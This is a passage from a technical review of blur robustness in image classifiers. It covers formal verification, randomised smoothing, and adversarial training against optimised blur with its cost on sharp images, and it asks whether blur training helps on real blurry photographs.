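The abstract reports that VeriS "successfully verifies" 78% of all 5,508 problems, which include audio and heart recordings. That figure counts every problem VeriS settled, including 760 where it found a counterexample. VeriS proved robustness in 64% of all the problems.

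### Giving each kernel weight its own variable

In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, the same researchers (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) present VeriDou, a tool that allows many more kernels because each kernel weight varies separately within its own limits. The blurred picture is still linear in the weights, so the same verifiers apply. VeriDou can also add separate noise to each pixel.

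They tested five small networks against kernels 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide, again allowing 30 seconds per problem. The table shows the αβ-CROWN verifier's results on 300 problems with motion blur at 0 degrees. The noise could change a pixel by up to 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Allowed changes | Proved | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
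| Line to one streak | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Free kernel weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Free weights, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Free weights, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

Most of the drop comes from the noise. The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* reports robustness accuracies of 56.3% for the first row and 16.7% for the last. The experimenters used only pictures that the networks already classified correctly, so certified accuracy over a whole test set would be lower. For a network with 80% clean accuracy, 56.3% would become 45%.

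Some of the extra counterexamples under free weights may not be blurs, because the weights don't have to sum to 1. In the paper's example of a 5 by 5 kernel for streaks between 0 and 45 degrees, 11 weights can each be as large as 0.2, so together they can reach 2.2, which would more than double the picture's brightness. The VeriS paper warns that values that vary separately may not sum to 1 and can lead to spurious results. Setting the central weight to 1 minus the sum of the others would keep the brightness fixed, and the picture would still be linear in the remaining weights. Duong and colleagues mention an earlier method that requires non-negative weights with a sum of 1.

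Letting the kernel weights vary freely helps with angles between the ones tested. Mixing a horizontal streak with one at 30 degrees gives two crossed streaks, not a single streak at 15 degrees. VeriDou instead frees every weight in the area a streak would sweep as it turned from one angle to the other. For angles from 0 to 30 degrees, αβ-CROWN proved 189 of 270 problems when the kernels were limited to mixes of streaks at fixed angles, and 98 when the weights were free. The free-weight set is safer to rely on, but it also contains many kernels that aren't streaks.

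Angle makes some difference on the line too. αβ-CROWN found 105 counterexamples at 45 degrees and 73 at 0, although the researchers describe the results as stable across angles. A diagonal streak is about 1.4 times as long as a streak at 0 degrees that crosses the same number of pixels, which may explain the gap.

The networks in these tests are much smaller than the ones ABBA attacked. The largest had 3.8 million parameters and took input images about 56 pixels wide, compared with 299 for the Inception networks. The results don't show that a verifier could finish on networks as large as Inception.

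### Voting over random blurs

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the network's size matters less. It blurs a picture many times at random, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, an attacker can't change the result by adding a limited amount of blur. *TSS* (2020) develops this approach with a smoothing strategy for each type of transformation.

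Gaussian blur is convenient because blurring with variance $a$ and then with variance $t$ is the same as blurring once with variance $a+t$, at least on an unbounded picture. An attacker's Gaussian blur therefore only shifts the range of blurs used in the vote. On a pixel grid with borders and cut-off kernels, the variances may add only approximately.

The guaranteed range follows from a short calculation. Suppose the voting system draws $t$ from an exponential distribution with mean $m$, and a share $p$ of the votes on the unattacked picture is correct. After the attack, the total variance is never below $a$, and the probability density above $a$ is $e^{a/m}$ times what it was. In the worst case, every vote with a variance below $a$ was correct and the attack removes them all. The share of correct votes is then still at least

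$$e^{a/m}\left(p - \left(1 - e^{-a/m}\right)\right) = 1 - e^{a/m}(1-p).$$

This stays above one half, so the correct label wins, as long as

$$a < m \ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

With $m = 4$ and $p = 0.95$, the limit on $a$ is 9.2, which corresponds to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 3 pixels. Nobody can measure $p$ exactly. If 1,000 random votes are all correct, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which limits the standard deviation to about 4.1 pixels.

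Each certificate takes many runs of the network and, unlike a verifier's proof, has a small chance of being wrong. It applies only to the system that votes over randomly blurred copies of the image, so the original classifier may still fail. The method certifies little unless the network classifies most of those copies correctly.

### Why motion blur is harder

Two motion blurs don't generally combine into another motion blur. Applying the three-pixel average twice gives weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which is not an evenly weighted streak of any length. Two streaks in different directions spread a point over a parallelogram. Similarly, blurring one disc with another gives a kernel with sloping sides rather than another disc. The vote on an attacked picture therefore includes copies that the vote on the original picture did not, so the calculation above no longer works.

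Arbitrary motion blur also has far more parameters than Gaussian blur, which has one. A 15 by 15 kernel has 224 free weights, and a vote over a single random length or angle gives no guarantee against changes in most of them.

*GSmooth* (2022) works around the first difficulty by training a surrogate neural network to imitate transformations that don't combine in this way, which it calls non-resolvable. It proves the certified range for the surrogate. It reports its strongest results on complex transformations such as zoom blur.

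The guarantee for the real blur then depends on how closely the surrogate matches it. The same issue arises in *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector. The manufacturer's model of optical blur contains operations that current verifiers can't handle, so the researchers trained a network to reproduce it from four numbers: the target's horizontal and vertical offset, its intensity and a blur parameter that depends on manufacturing. They consider the approximation error negligible next to the sensor's noise. This is reasonable as an engineering argument, but a proof about the manufacturer's model would also need a bound on that error and on how much it could change the detector's output.

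### Moving objects and scenes with depth

VeriS and VeriDou apply one kernel to the whole image, so their certificates don't cover objects that move separately from the background or defocus that varies with depth. VeriS can also handle changes that vary with position, but *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* tests these only on audio and heart recordings. The verifier settled 49% of those problems, compared with 94% of the single-kernel problems. For one audio network, the layers that encode the change raised the number of neurons from 41,000 to 48 million.

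*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers three-dimensional camera movement, but as a change of viewpoint rather than as blur. Proving that a classifier is correct at every viewpoint along a path doesn't prove that it is correct on the blurred photograph, which averages those views. For example, the tiny network with the constant 1.2 classified two pictures correctly but misclassified their average.

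Existing verifiers could handle part of ABBA's attack. If the object mask and both shifts are fixed, the blurred picture is linear in the weights, so using separate blur strengths for the object and the background would give a flat two-dimensional set of pictures instead of a line. The shifts are harder to verify because the picture doesn't change linearly with them, and focus distance has the same problem. Trying 100 focus distances at seven apertures, as suggested earlier, would certify those 700 settings but none in between.

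## How is a classifier trained against adversarial blur, and what does it cost on sharp images?

Unlike verifiers and purifiers, adversarial training changes the classifier's weights, which usually reduces its accuracy on sharp images. Only two published experiments appear to measure this reduction for optimised blur, and one of them is on deepfake detection.

### The training objective

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search for the worst blur parameters $\varepsilon$ in the allowed set $\Omega$ inside a second optimisation, over the network's weights $\theta$:

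$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\varepsilon \in \Omega}\; \mathcal{L}\big(c_\theta(f(x,\varepsilon)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pictures $x$ with labels $y$, $c_\theta$ is the classifier and $f$ applies the blur. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of sharp training pictures.
2. For each picture, search $\Omega$ for the blur that most raises the current network's loss.
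3. Blur the pictures, and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on them. This step treats the blurs as fixed.
4. Discard the blurs and take the next batch.

New blurs are needed because every update to the network changes which blurs do the most harm. The search in step 2 must also keep every kernel a true blur, or the network will be trained partly on brightness changes.

This objective includes sharp pictures only if $\Omega$ contains the kernel that changes nothing. Wang, Guo and Zuo (2021), in *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game*, give a common alternative, which adds the loss on the original picture:

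$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(c_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\varepsilon \in \Omega}\; \mathcal{L}\big(c_\theta(f(x,\varepsilon)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

A larger $\beta$ gives attacked pictures more influence. TRADES, a method that *SORA* (2026) describes in a study of faster adversarial training, keeps the first term but replaces the second with

$$\beta \max_{\varepsilon \in \Omega}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(c_\theta(x)\,\|\,c_\theta(f(x,\varepsilon))\big).$$

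$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities for the two pictures differ. The network therefore learns to give the same answer before and after the attack. TRADES was designed for noise, and *SORA* uses TRADES on CIFAR-10 with $\beta = 6$ and ten search steps. Adapting it to blur would only require changing $f$ and $\Omega$, but no test of that version appears to have been published.

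### Choosing the training blurs, and the computing cost

The search in step 2 takes most of the computing time, but faster substitutes exist. The table gives the rough computing time per picture, measured in ordinary training steps. It assumes that a gradient step takes as long as a training step, and that running the network once without computing gradients takes a third as long. A ten-step attack produces the fixed batch before training, and the network then trains on it 100 times.

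| How the blur is chosen | Cost |
|---|---|
| One random blur | 1 |
| Fixed batch of attacked pictures | 1.1 |
| Gradient search, one step | 2 |
| Worst of ten random blurs | 4.3 |
| Gradient search, ten steps | 11 |

These figures exclude the computation needed to blur the images, which is usually small. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* reports that even corruptions that account for scene depth add little computation when generated during training.

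Random blur takes little compute but rarely finds a network's weak points. In the earlier example of an object at three positions, only about 2% of the permitted weightings fooled the classifier. Ten random weightings would include one that fools it about a fifth of the time. A hundred would do so nine times in ten, but trying them would take as much compute as about 34 training steps. A gradient search is more efficient because the gradient shows which weights to raise.

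One gradient step can produce a strong attack. Wang and colleagues' blur gives each pixel its own Gaussian kernel, and the attacker chooses the standard deviations. On ImageNet pictures, one step cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 77.2% to 21.5%. The same blurred pictures lowered the accuracy of two other networks by only about 9 points, so most of the drop came from fitting the blur to Inception-v3.

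Wang and colleagues note that more search steps make the attack stronger but training slower. As an alternative, they train a second network, a generator, to predict the standard deviations in one pass, much as JAMANet does for trackers. The amount of computation the attack needs then depends on the size of the generator rather than the number of steps.

Adversarial augmentation, which trains on a fixed batch of adversarially blurred images, is the weaker method but takes almost no extra computation. Guo and colleagues trained on ABBA images this way but did not report accuracy on clean images.

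Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, search a much wider set of image changes than blur alone. They optimise the parameters of networks that turn one image into another, so the result may not be a blur. A change in clean accuracy under this method would therefore not measure the effect of training against blur.

### The adversarially trained baseline in the NAPPure paper

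Nan and colleagues made the most direct measurement when they adversarially trained classifiers to compare them with their purifier. They used the 5 by 5 attack described earlier, which starts from a uniform blur with every weight at 0.04 and changes each weight by up to 0.025. If the weights sum to 1, the attacker can shift at most 30% of the total, by raising 12 weights and lowering 12 others. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

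| Dataset and training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ordinary | 95.11 | 57.42 |
| GTSRB, adversarial | 89.45 | 61.72 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.68 | 9.57 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 78.32 | 20.11 |

On traffic signs, adversarial training lowers accuracy on sharp pictures by 5.7 points and raises it on attacked ones by 4.3. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy on sharp pictures by 18.4 points and raises it on attacked ones by 10.5. Training would raise overall accuracy only if more than 57% of the traffic signs, or 64% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, were attacked. Few systems face attacks that often, although a single error under attack might do more harm than an ordinary one.

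Nan and colleagues also trained classifiers against geometric distortion, an occluding patch and noise. The next table gives the points of clean accuracy lost and robust accuracy gained for each.

| Attack | GTSRB, lost | GTSRB, gained | CIFAR-10, lost | CIFAR-10, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 5.7 | 4.3 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Distortion | 3.5 | 18.2 | 22.5 | 14.3 |
| Patch | 2.5 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 65.6 |
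| Noise | 6.8 | 44.7 | 16.8 | 35.4 |

On both datasets, training against blur gains the least accuracy under attack for each point of accuracy lost on sharp images. This doesn't prove that blur is harder to train against, because there is no way to set equivalent limits on blur and noise. On GTSRB, the undefended classifier was also much more accurate under blur than under the other attacks, so training had less room to improve it.

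The trained CIFAR-10 classifier still fails on four out of five attacked pictures. The attack's stated limit also allows changes in brightness. If the implementation does too, the accuracy lost on sharp images and the accuracy gained on attacked ones are partly due to training against brightness changes.

### Is the gain larger than the sampling error?

The GTSRB gain of 4.3 points is a rise from 294 to 316 correct images out of 512 test images. If the two counts came from separate samples, the gain would have a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of about −1.7 to +10.3 points. That interval includes zero, so by this calculation the training may not have helped.

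Both classifiers presumably labelled the same 512 images, which makes the comparison more precise. The size of this benefit depends on how many images only one of them labelled correctly. A net gain of 22 images would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if there were fewer than about 126 such images, and the published results don't include that number.

The loss of accuracy on sharp images is better established than the gain on blurred ones. On sharp traffic signs, the loss is 29 images, which would be more than three standard errors even if the accuracies had been measured on separate samples. Both changes on CIFAR-10 are even larger relative to their standard errors. But these standard errors account only for the choice of test images. Training the same network again from a different random start can also change its accuracy, and the paper gives only one figure for each setting.

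### Why accuracy on sharp pictures might fall

Blur removes fine detail, and a classifier that must work without it may have to give up correct answers on sharp pictures. Suppose three quarters of all pictures show the stripes 9, 0, 0 and belong to class A, and the rest are plain grey, 3, 3, 3, and belong to class B. A three-pixel average turns the stripes into the same grey. The classifier then sees only two kinds of picture, and these are its options:

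| Answer to stripes | Answer to grey | Accuracy, sharp | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 100% | 25% |
| A | A | 75% | 75% |
| B | A | 0% | 75% |
| B | B | 25% | 25% |

No classifier can reach both 100% accuracy on sharp pictures and 75% on blurred ones, because the blur removes the only difference between the classes. Labelling every picture A raises accuracy on blurred pictures by 50 percentage points and lowers it on sharp ones by 25.

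The table also shows an avoidable loss of accuracy on sharp pictures. A network trained only on blurred pictures never sees stripes, so answering A to everything scores the same in training as answering B to stripes and A to grey. The second strategy gets every sharp picture wrong. Adding sharp pictures to the training data would rule it out without lowering accuracy on blurred ones.

The NAPPure baseline may have suffered this kind of loss. A noise attack can always add no noise, so training against the worst noise also covers the clean picture. The kernel attack can't leave the picture sharp, because the kernel's centre weight can't exceed 0.065 and a sharp picture needs a centre weight of 1. Nan and colleagues say they trained the baseline on adversarial examples and don't mention sharp pictures. If they used only adversarial examples, the training objective did not reward accuracy on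 sharp pictures.

Nan and colleagues used ready-made classifiers as their undefended ones, so some of the lost accuracy may come from differences in training length or settings rather than from blur. Training against a patch that covers only 5% of the picture lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on CIFAR-10, which may be a sign of this. Retraining the undefended classifiers on sharp pictures, with the same settings as the adversarially trained ones, would show how much of the 18.4-point loss comes from these differences.

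The attack may also make some pictures unrecognisable. In pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10, averaging over 5 by 5 pixels can wipe out a small animal's features. Training would then teach the network to give confident labels to pictures that contain no evidence for them. People could check this by labelling the attacked pictures, but the paper reports no such test.

The NAPPure experiments don't directly test any of these explanations. They could all be true at once, and only the loss of fine detail would lower accuracy on sharp images no matter how training was changed.

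### Random blur and mixtures of sharp and blurred pictures

The NAPPure comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on random blur of equal strength. The simplest version would train on the uniform 5 by 5 kernel, and another would train on kernels drawn at random from the attacker's set. If either did as well under attack as the adversarially trained classifier, the gradient search during training would be unnecessary.

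Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026). They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times per setting, applying Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 pixels to between 0% and 100% of the training images. The uniform 5 by 5 kernel spreads light about as far as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.4 pixels, which falls between their two stronger blurs.

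On blurred test pictures, most of the improvement in loss came from blurring 5% of the training pictures, and larger shares added little. On sharp test pictures, the loss generally rose with the share of blurred training pictures, and the strongest blur raised it most. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues conclude that corrupting 10% of the training pictures is enough for a large improvement, with minimal effect on performance on clean pictures.

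Adversarial training might also lose less accuracy on sharp images with a mixture like this. But the experiment measures average performance on one fixed blur, so it doesn't show how the networks would do against an attacker who tunes the kernel. A network trained mostly on sharp pictures, with optimised blur on the rest, still needs to be tested.

### How strong should the training attack be?

Training on stronger blur looks better when the test pictures are also strongly blurred. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned networks on Gaussian blur at several strengths, and the strongest gave the highest accuracy on new blurred pictures. The paper calls this adversarial training, although the blur was fixed in advance. The result doesn't show which strength is best for a system that mostly processes sharp pictures.

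Results for noise show how much this choice matters. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks, using only 100 of ImageNet's categories because adversarial training takes so much computing. The table shows some of their ResNet-50 results for noise with a limited $L_2$ norm. The robustness score is a network's total accuracy over six noise strengths, as a percentage of the total when adversarial training's best accuracy at each strength is used. A score of 100 therefore roughly matches the best known result.

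| Noise limit in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 17.2 |
| 150 | 86.6 | 49.4 |
| 600 | 84.7 | 71.6 |
| 2,400 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| 4,800 | 68.3 | 87.7 |

The mildest training raised the score by 32 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. Doubling the limit from 2,400 to 4,800 lowered clean accuracy by another 8.5 points without raising the score further. An experimenter who tried only the highest limit would have greatly overestimated the loss of clean accuracy needed for robustness.

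Kang and colleagues therefore let the training limit differ from the test limit, and compare defences with the best result across training limits. Nan and colleagues report one blur-trained classifier per dataset and don't give its training limit, number of search steps or length of training. Training with milder blur might have reduced accuracy on sharp images less while improving accuracy on blurred images as much.

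Nan and colleagues' baselines may have had room for improvement. Their CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained against noise of up to 8 brightness levels had a clean accuracy of 79.9%. In a 2023 revision of *Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues report 86.1% for a network of the same family trained with the same noise limit. However, lower clean accuracy can accompany higher robustness, and the two papers don't test these networks against the same attack.

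### Larger images and newer networks

Nan and colleagues' ImageNet results don't include an adversarially trained classifier, so the drop in sharp-image accuracy from training against their blur is known only for images 32 pixels wide. The same kernel covers a much smaller part of a larger image and leaves more of the object visible, so the drop could well be smaller. But fine texture separates many of ImageNet's thousand categories, so it could also be larger.

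Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-UA, doesn't show how to train a classifier against adversarial blur or how that training affects accuracy on sharp images. Its nineteen attacks include a blur, but the blur is not among the eight core attacks behind the main results, and the rules forbid defenders from training on the attacks in the test.

In their results, training against noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 76.1% to 69.1% with the mildest noise and to 54.5% with the strongest. With noise held to an intermediate limit of 4 brightness levels, ResNet-50 reached 63.9%, whereas a vision transformer trained with the same limit reached 76.8%. A newer network can therefore be as accurate after adversarial training as ResNet-50 is without it, so losses measured on older networks are a poor guide to the accuracy a defender would get today.

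Augmentation can also recover some of the lost clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined noise training with PixMix, which blends training pictures with other patterned images. Clean accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.1% at the higher noise limit and from 89.3% to 91.4% at the lower one. Average accuracy on the benchmark's attacks also rose. Nobody appears to have tried this with adversarial blur.

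### A deepfake detector trained on adversarial blur

Wang and colleagues trained a network to tell real faces from manipulated ones. They used adversarial blur to hide fine traces that are easy to spot but specific to one manipulation technique, so that the network would learn more general traces. They also tested ordinary Gaussian blur as a random control, which the NAPPure comparison lacks.

The table shows percentage accuracy on unattacked pictures made with the same manipulation technique and saved at the same quality as those used in training. In the version with two generators, one blurs the real faces and the other blurs the fake ones.

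| Training | Uncompressed | Lightly compressed | Heavily compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.24 | 95.40 | 81.65 |
| Random Gaussian blur | 99.24 | 95.95 | 81.83 |
| Adversarial blur, one gradient step | 99.10 | 94.60 | 80.52 |
| Adversarial blur, one generator | 97.75 | 94.96 | 81.05 |
| Adversarial blur, two generators | 99.04 | 95.26 | 87.02 |
| Adversarial noise | 99.04 | 93.69 | 80.15 |

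Training on adversarial blur from a gradient step lowers the detector's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, far less than in the NAPPure experiments, and training on random blur doesn't lower it. With two generators, accuracy on heavily compressed images rises by 5 points. When Wang and colleagues trained on images of all three qualities together, accuracy rose from 81.35% to 83.25% with the gradient step and to 84.10% with two generators.

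Several differences from the NAPPure baseline could explain why performance on sharp images drops less. The generator versions include the loss on the original pictures. The blur is also milder, with a starting standard deviation of 1 pixel on larger pictures, and the detector has only two classes to separate. The experiment changes all of these at once, so it can't show which one matters.

The small losses are also uncertain, because the test set has 140 real videos and the fakes made from them, and frames from the same video resemble each other. A loss of 0.8 points on lightly compressed images amounts to about two videos' worth of frames.

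Wang and colleagues wanted to improve detection of unfamiliar fakes, so they didn't attack the trained detectors with blur. Their results show that training on adversarial blur can leave detectors only slightly worse on unattacked pictures, but not how much more robust to blur it makes them.

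## Does training on adversarial blur help with real camera shake and focus errors?

A classifier trained on adversarial blur might make fewer errors under the same attack, under other synthetic blurs, or on photographs with real camera blur. Each of these improvements needs a separate test, because a network can learn little beyond the peculiarities of its training blurs.

Nan and colleagues measured gains of 4 and 11 points, but only against the attack they used in training. Guo and colleagues tested a different synthetic blur. Researchers have compared many training methods on several collections of blurred photographs, but none of those methods optimises a blur.

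### ABBA images and the motion blur in ImageNet-C

Guo and colleagues trained one Inception-ResNet-v2 model on 1.1 million sharp ImageNet pictures and another on 1.3 million pictures, 200,000 of them blurred by ABBA. Training with the ABBA pictures cut the error rate on ImageNet-C's motion-blurred pictures from 73.0% to 53.2%.

The improvement is too large to be chance, since ImageNet-C has 250,000 motion-blurred pictures, and it occurs on blurs that ABBA didn't produce. But the two kinds of blur are similar. ImageNet-C smears the whole picture along a straight line, and ABBA moves the object and the background along straight lines. A network trained on 200,000 pictures blurred along random straight lines might have done just as well or better.

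Guo and colleagues didn't train a network on random streaks, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point gain comes from optimising the blur. Some of it could come from simply including blurred pictures. These made up about 15% of their larger training set, and Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues got most of their improvement from a fixed blur on only 5% of theirs. The larger set also has 18% more pictures, so the network trained on it got more training if both networks went through their sets the same number of times.

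The baseline's 73.0% error rate is oddly high. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 61% of the same motion-blurred pictures wrong, and Inception-ResNet-v2 is normally more accurate than ResNet-50 on sharp pictures. Guo and colleagues may have undertrained their baseline or prepared the test pictures differently. If they undertrained it, extra training pictures of any kind could have helped it more than usual.

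The ABBA paper concludes that the result strongly demonstrates the attack's value for blur robustness. A more cautious reading is that adding blur to a network's training makes it much more accurate on straight motion blur. The supplement doesn't give either network's accuracy on sharp pictures, defocus blur, new ABBA attacks or photographs with real blur.

### AdvBlur doesn't optimise its blur

In *AdvBlur*, Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They added what they call adversarial blurred images to the training set.

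These images come from a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it, here in a square 151 pixels wide. The filter is the same for every picture and doesn't depend on the classifier. It has no blur kernel because a median isn't an average. The experimenters compared four filters by eye and chose this one because it removed the blood vessels and left only the background.

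The training goal also differs from that of training against blur, which should teach a network to recognise what a blurred picture shows. This network learns to give a sharp picture the correct one of five grades, but to give every grade a probability of 0.2 when the picture is blurred. That may be sensible for a retina without visible vessels, but it doesn't help with grading a slightly unfocused photograph.

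The comparison of filters doesn't test optimised blur either, because all four filters are fixed. Average accuracy on three outside collections was 68.7% with the median filter and about 57% with Gaussian, box or bilateral filters.

In an experiment closer to real focus errors, Kanagalingam and colleagues removed photographs rejected for poor quality from both training and testing. Average accuracy on the outside collections hardly changed, from 68.6% to 68.5%. But the rejected photographs include those with uneven lighting or low contrast as well as those with severe blur, so drawing any conclusion about focus would require accuracy on the blurred ones alone.

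### Photographs that people called blurry

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, built a test set called Real Blurry Images to check whether a model's performance on ImageNet-C's synthetic blurs predicts its performance on real blur. They searched Flickr for ImageNet category names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. The blur could come from camera shake, a moving subject or poor focus, and some of it may have been deliberate.

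The table shows ResNet-50's error rates in per cent after different kinds of training. The fourth column is the average error rate on ImageNet-C's defocus, motion, zoom and glass blurs.

| Training | Synthetic motion | Synthetic defocus | Four synthetic blurs | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61 | 61 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 60 | 57 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Style transfer | 55 | 57 | 61 | 56.7 |
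| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 53 | 56 | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 46 | 52 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 51 | 48 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 39 | 41 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial noise | 72 | 80 | 74 | 71.6 |

Style transfer repaints training pictures in the style of artworks. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection with about ten times as many labelled pictures. AugMix combines simple edits, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment produces varied distortions by passing each picture through an image-processing network whose internal workings it has disturbed.

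Every method that reduced errors on synthetic blur also reduced them on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as support for using ImageNet-C as a stand-in for real corruption. The synthetic results are a good guide to whether a method helps on photographs, but not to how much it helps. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on photographs. Each method alone cut it by 10 or 11 points on synthetic blur and a little over 4 on photographs.

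With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 7-point gain is too large to attribute to the choice of photographs, but the set is too small to show whether AugMix or DeepAugment is better, and gains of 2 points are doubtful.

Other ways of improving the network kept more of their benefit when tested on photographs instead of synthetic blur. Using ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, reduced error by 7 points on synthetic blur and 4.4 points on photographs. Pretraining reduced it by 6 and 3.9 points. This is plausibly because a better network recognises difficult photographs better whatever is wrong with them, whereas augmentation partly teaches the network what processed pictures look like.

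DeepAugment and AugMix gained 22 points on synthetic motion blur, close to the 20 points gained with ABBA images. If ABBA's gain shrank as much on the Flickr photographs, it would be 6 or 7 points. This is only a guess, because DeepAugment and AugMix also gained 20 points on defocus, for which Guo and colleagues have no result. If ABBA images help only with movement, their benefit depends on how many of the photographs show movement.

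Training on adversarial noise is the only method in the table that searches for the worst case. It raised the error on photographs by 13 points and the error on sharp ImageNet pictures from 23.9% to 46.2%. This network is a poor example of its kind, since the ResNet-50 that Kaufmann and colleagues trained at the same noise limit was wrong on only 36.1% of sharp pictures. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect a worst-case search over one kind of change to help with another.

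### Photographs taken by blind people

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduces VizWiz-Classification, a test set of 8,900 photographs that blind people took to find out what something was. Unlike Flickr users, who choose which photographs to share, they couldn't check the pictures first, so flaws occur in their natural proportions. The test set covers 200 ImageNet categories, and a prediction counts as correct if it names any of the listed objects in the photograph.

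The quality labels come from *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), for which five paid workers judged each photograph. Bafghi and Gurari count a flaw if at least two of the five reported it, which gives 2,528 blurred photographs. The workers marked whether a photograph was blurry but not why, so camera shake and focus error again share one label.

Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 existing classifiers. On average, accuracy was 6 points lower on blurred photographs than on those labelled as having no flaws. This probably understates the effect of a flaw, because some photographs are counted as both flawed and unflawed. Only 7,147 photographs have quality labels, but 3,949 count as unflawed and 5,193 as flawed, so at least 1,995 must be in both groups. Presumably some workers reported a flaw in these photographs and others didn't.

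A blurred photograph can also have other flaws, such as poor framing, which is the most common flaw in the set. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) uses a statistical model to estimate the separate effect of each flaw on CLIP, a family of networks trained on captioned pictures. The same approach would suit a comparison of training methods, but it can't separate shake from focus error when a single label covers both.

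#### Do gains on ImageNet-C carry over?

Bafghi and Gurari compared accuracy on ImageNet-C's blurs with accuracy on the blurred photographs for 90 of the classifiers. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.42, so a classifier that is 10 points better on synthetic blur is typically about 4 points better on real blur. This roughly agrees with the Flickr results.

But the slope compares different networks as well as different training, and this hides a disagreement. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of several versions of ResNet-50 listed in the supplement. The flawed photographs include some with poor framing, rotation or bad lighting, and about half are blurred. There are no published figures for these versions on the blurred photographs alone.

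| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | VizWiz, unflawed | VizWiz, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 37.1 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 34.9 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 56.7 | 44.5 | 34.1 |
| Random motion blur | 67.5 | 37.9 | 39.6 | 30.2 |
| Random defocus blur | 31.9 | 18.2 | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| Random zoom blur | 61.3 | 32.5 | 36.6 | 28.3 |
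| Adversarial noise | 62.4 | 32.2 | 31.9 | 19.5 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 17 points but lowered it on flawed photographs by 3. On the Flickr photographs, the same combination reduced the error rate by 7 points. The slope across all the networks is positive because larger and newer networks tend to do better on everything, not because augmentation helped on the flawed photographs.

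Bafghi and Gurari suggest that methods designed with ImageNet-C in mind become too specialised in synthetic corruption. The problem seems broader, because in their results the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix also lowered accuracy on photographs without flaws by 3.2 points. It seems to have made the network slightly worse at recognising objects in this kind of photograph, with little effect on the share of accuracy lost to flaws. Accuracy on flawed photographs was 78% of accuracy on unflawed ones after ordinary training and 77% after DeepAugment and AugMix.

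Neither augmentation has much to do with framing or rotation, so problems with these may also hide a benefit against blur. Publishing each network's accuracy on the 2,528 blurred photographs would show whether the VizWiz-Classification results contradict those from the Flickr set.

#### Networks trained on random blur

The supplement also includes three networks, each trained on one of ImageNet-C's motion, defocus or zoom blurs. None did as well as the ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs. The network trained on motion blur scored 6.9 points lower than the ResNet-50 on flawed photographs and 8.1 points lower on unflawed ones, so flaws reduced both networks' scores by about the same proportion.

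This result may be only weak evidence against training on blur, because the network also lost 8.6 points on sharp ImageNet pictures. The one trained on zoom blur lost 14.8, and the one trained on defocus blur fell to 31.9%, less than half the usual accuracy. Losses that large suggest that their training included few or no sharp pictures, which would lower accuracy on any photograph. Bafghi and Gurari took all three networks from an earlier collection of classifiers and say only that their training used corrupted images.

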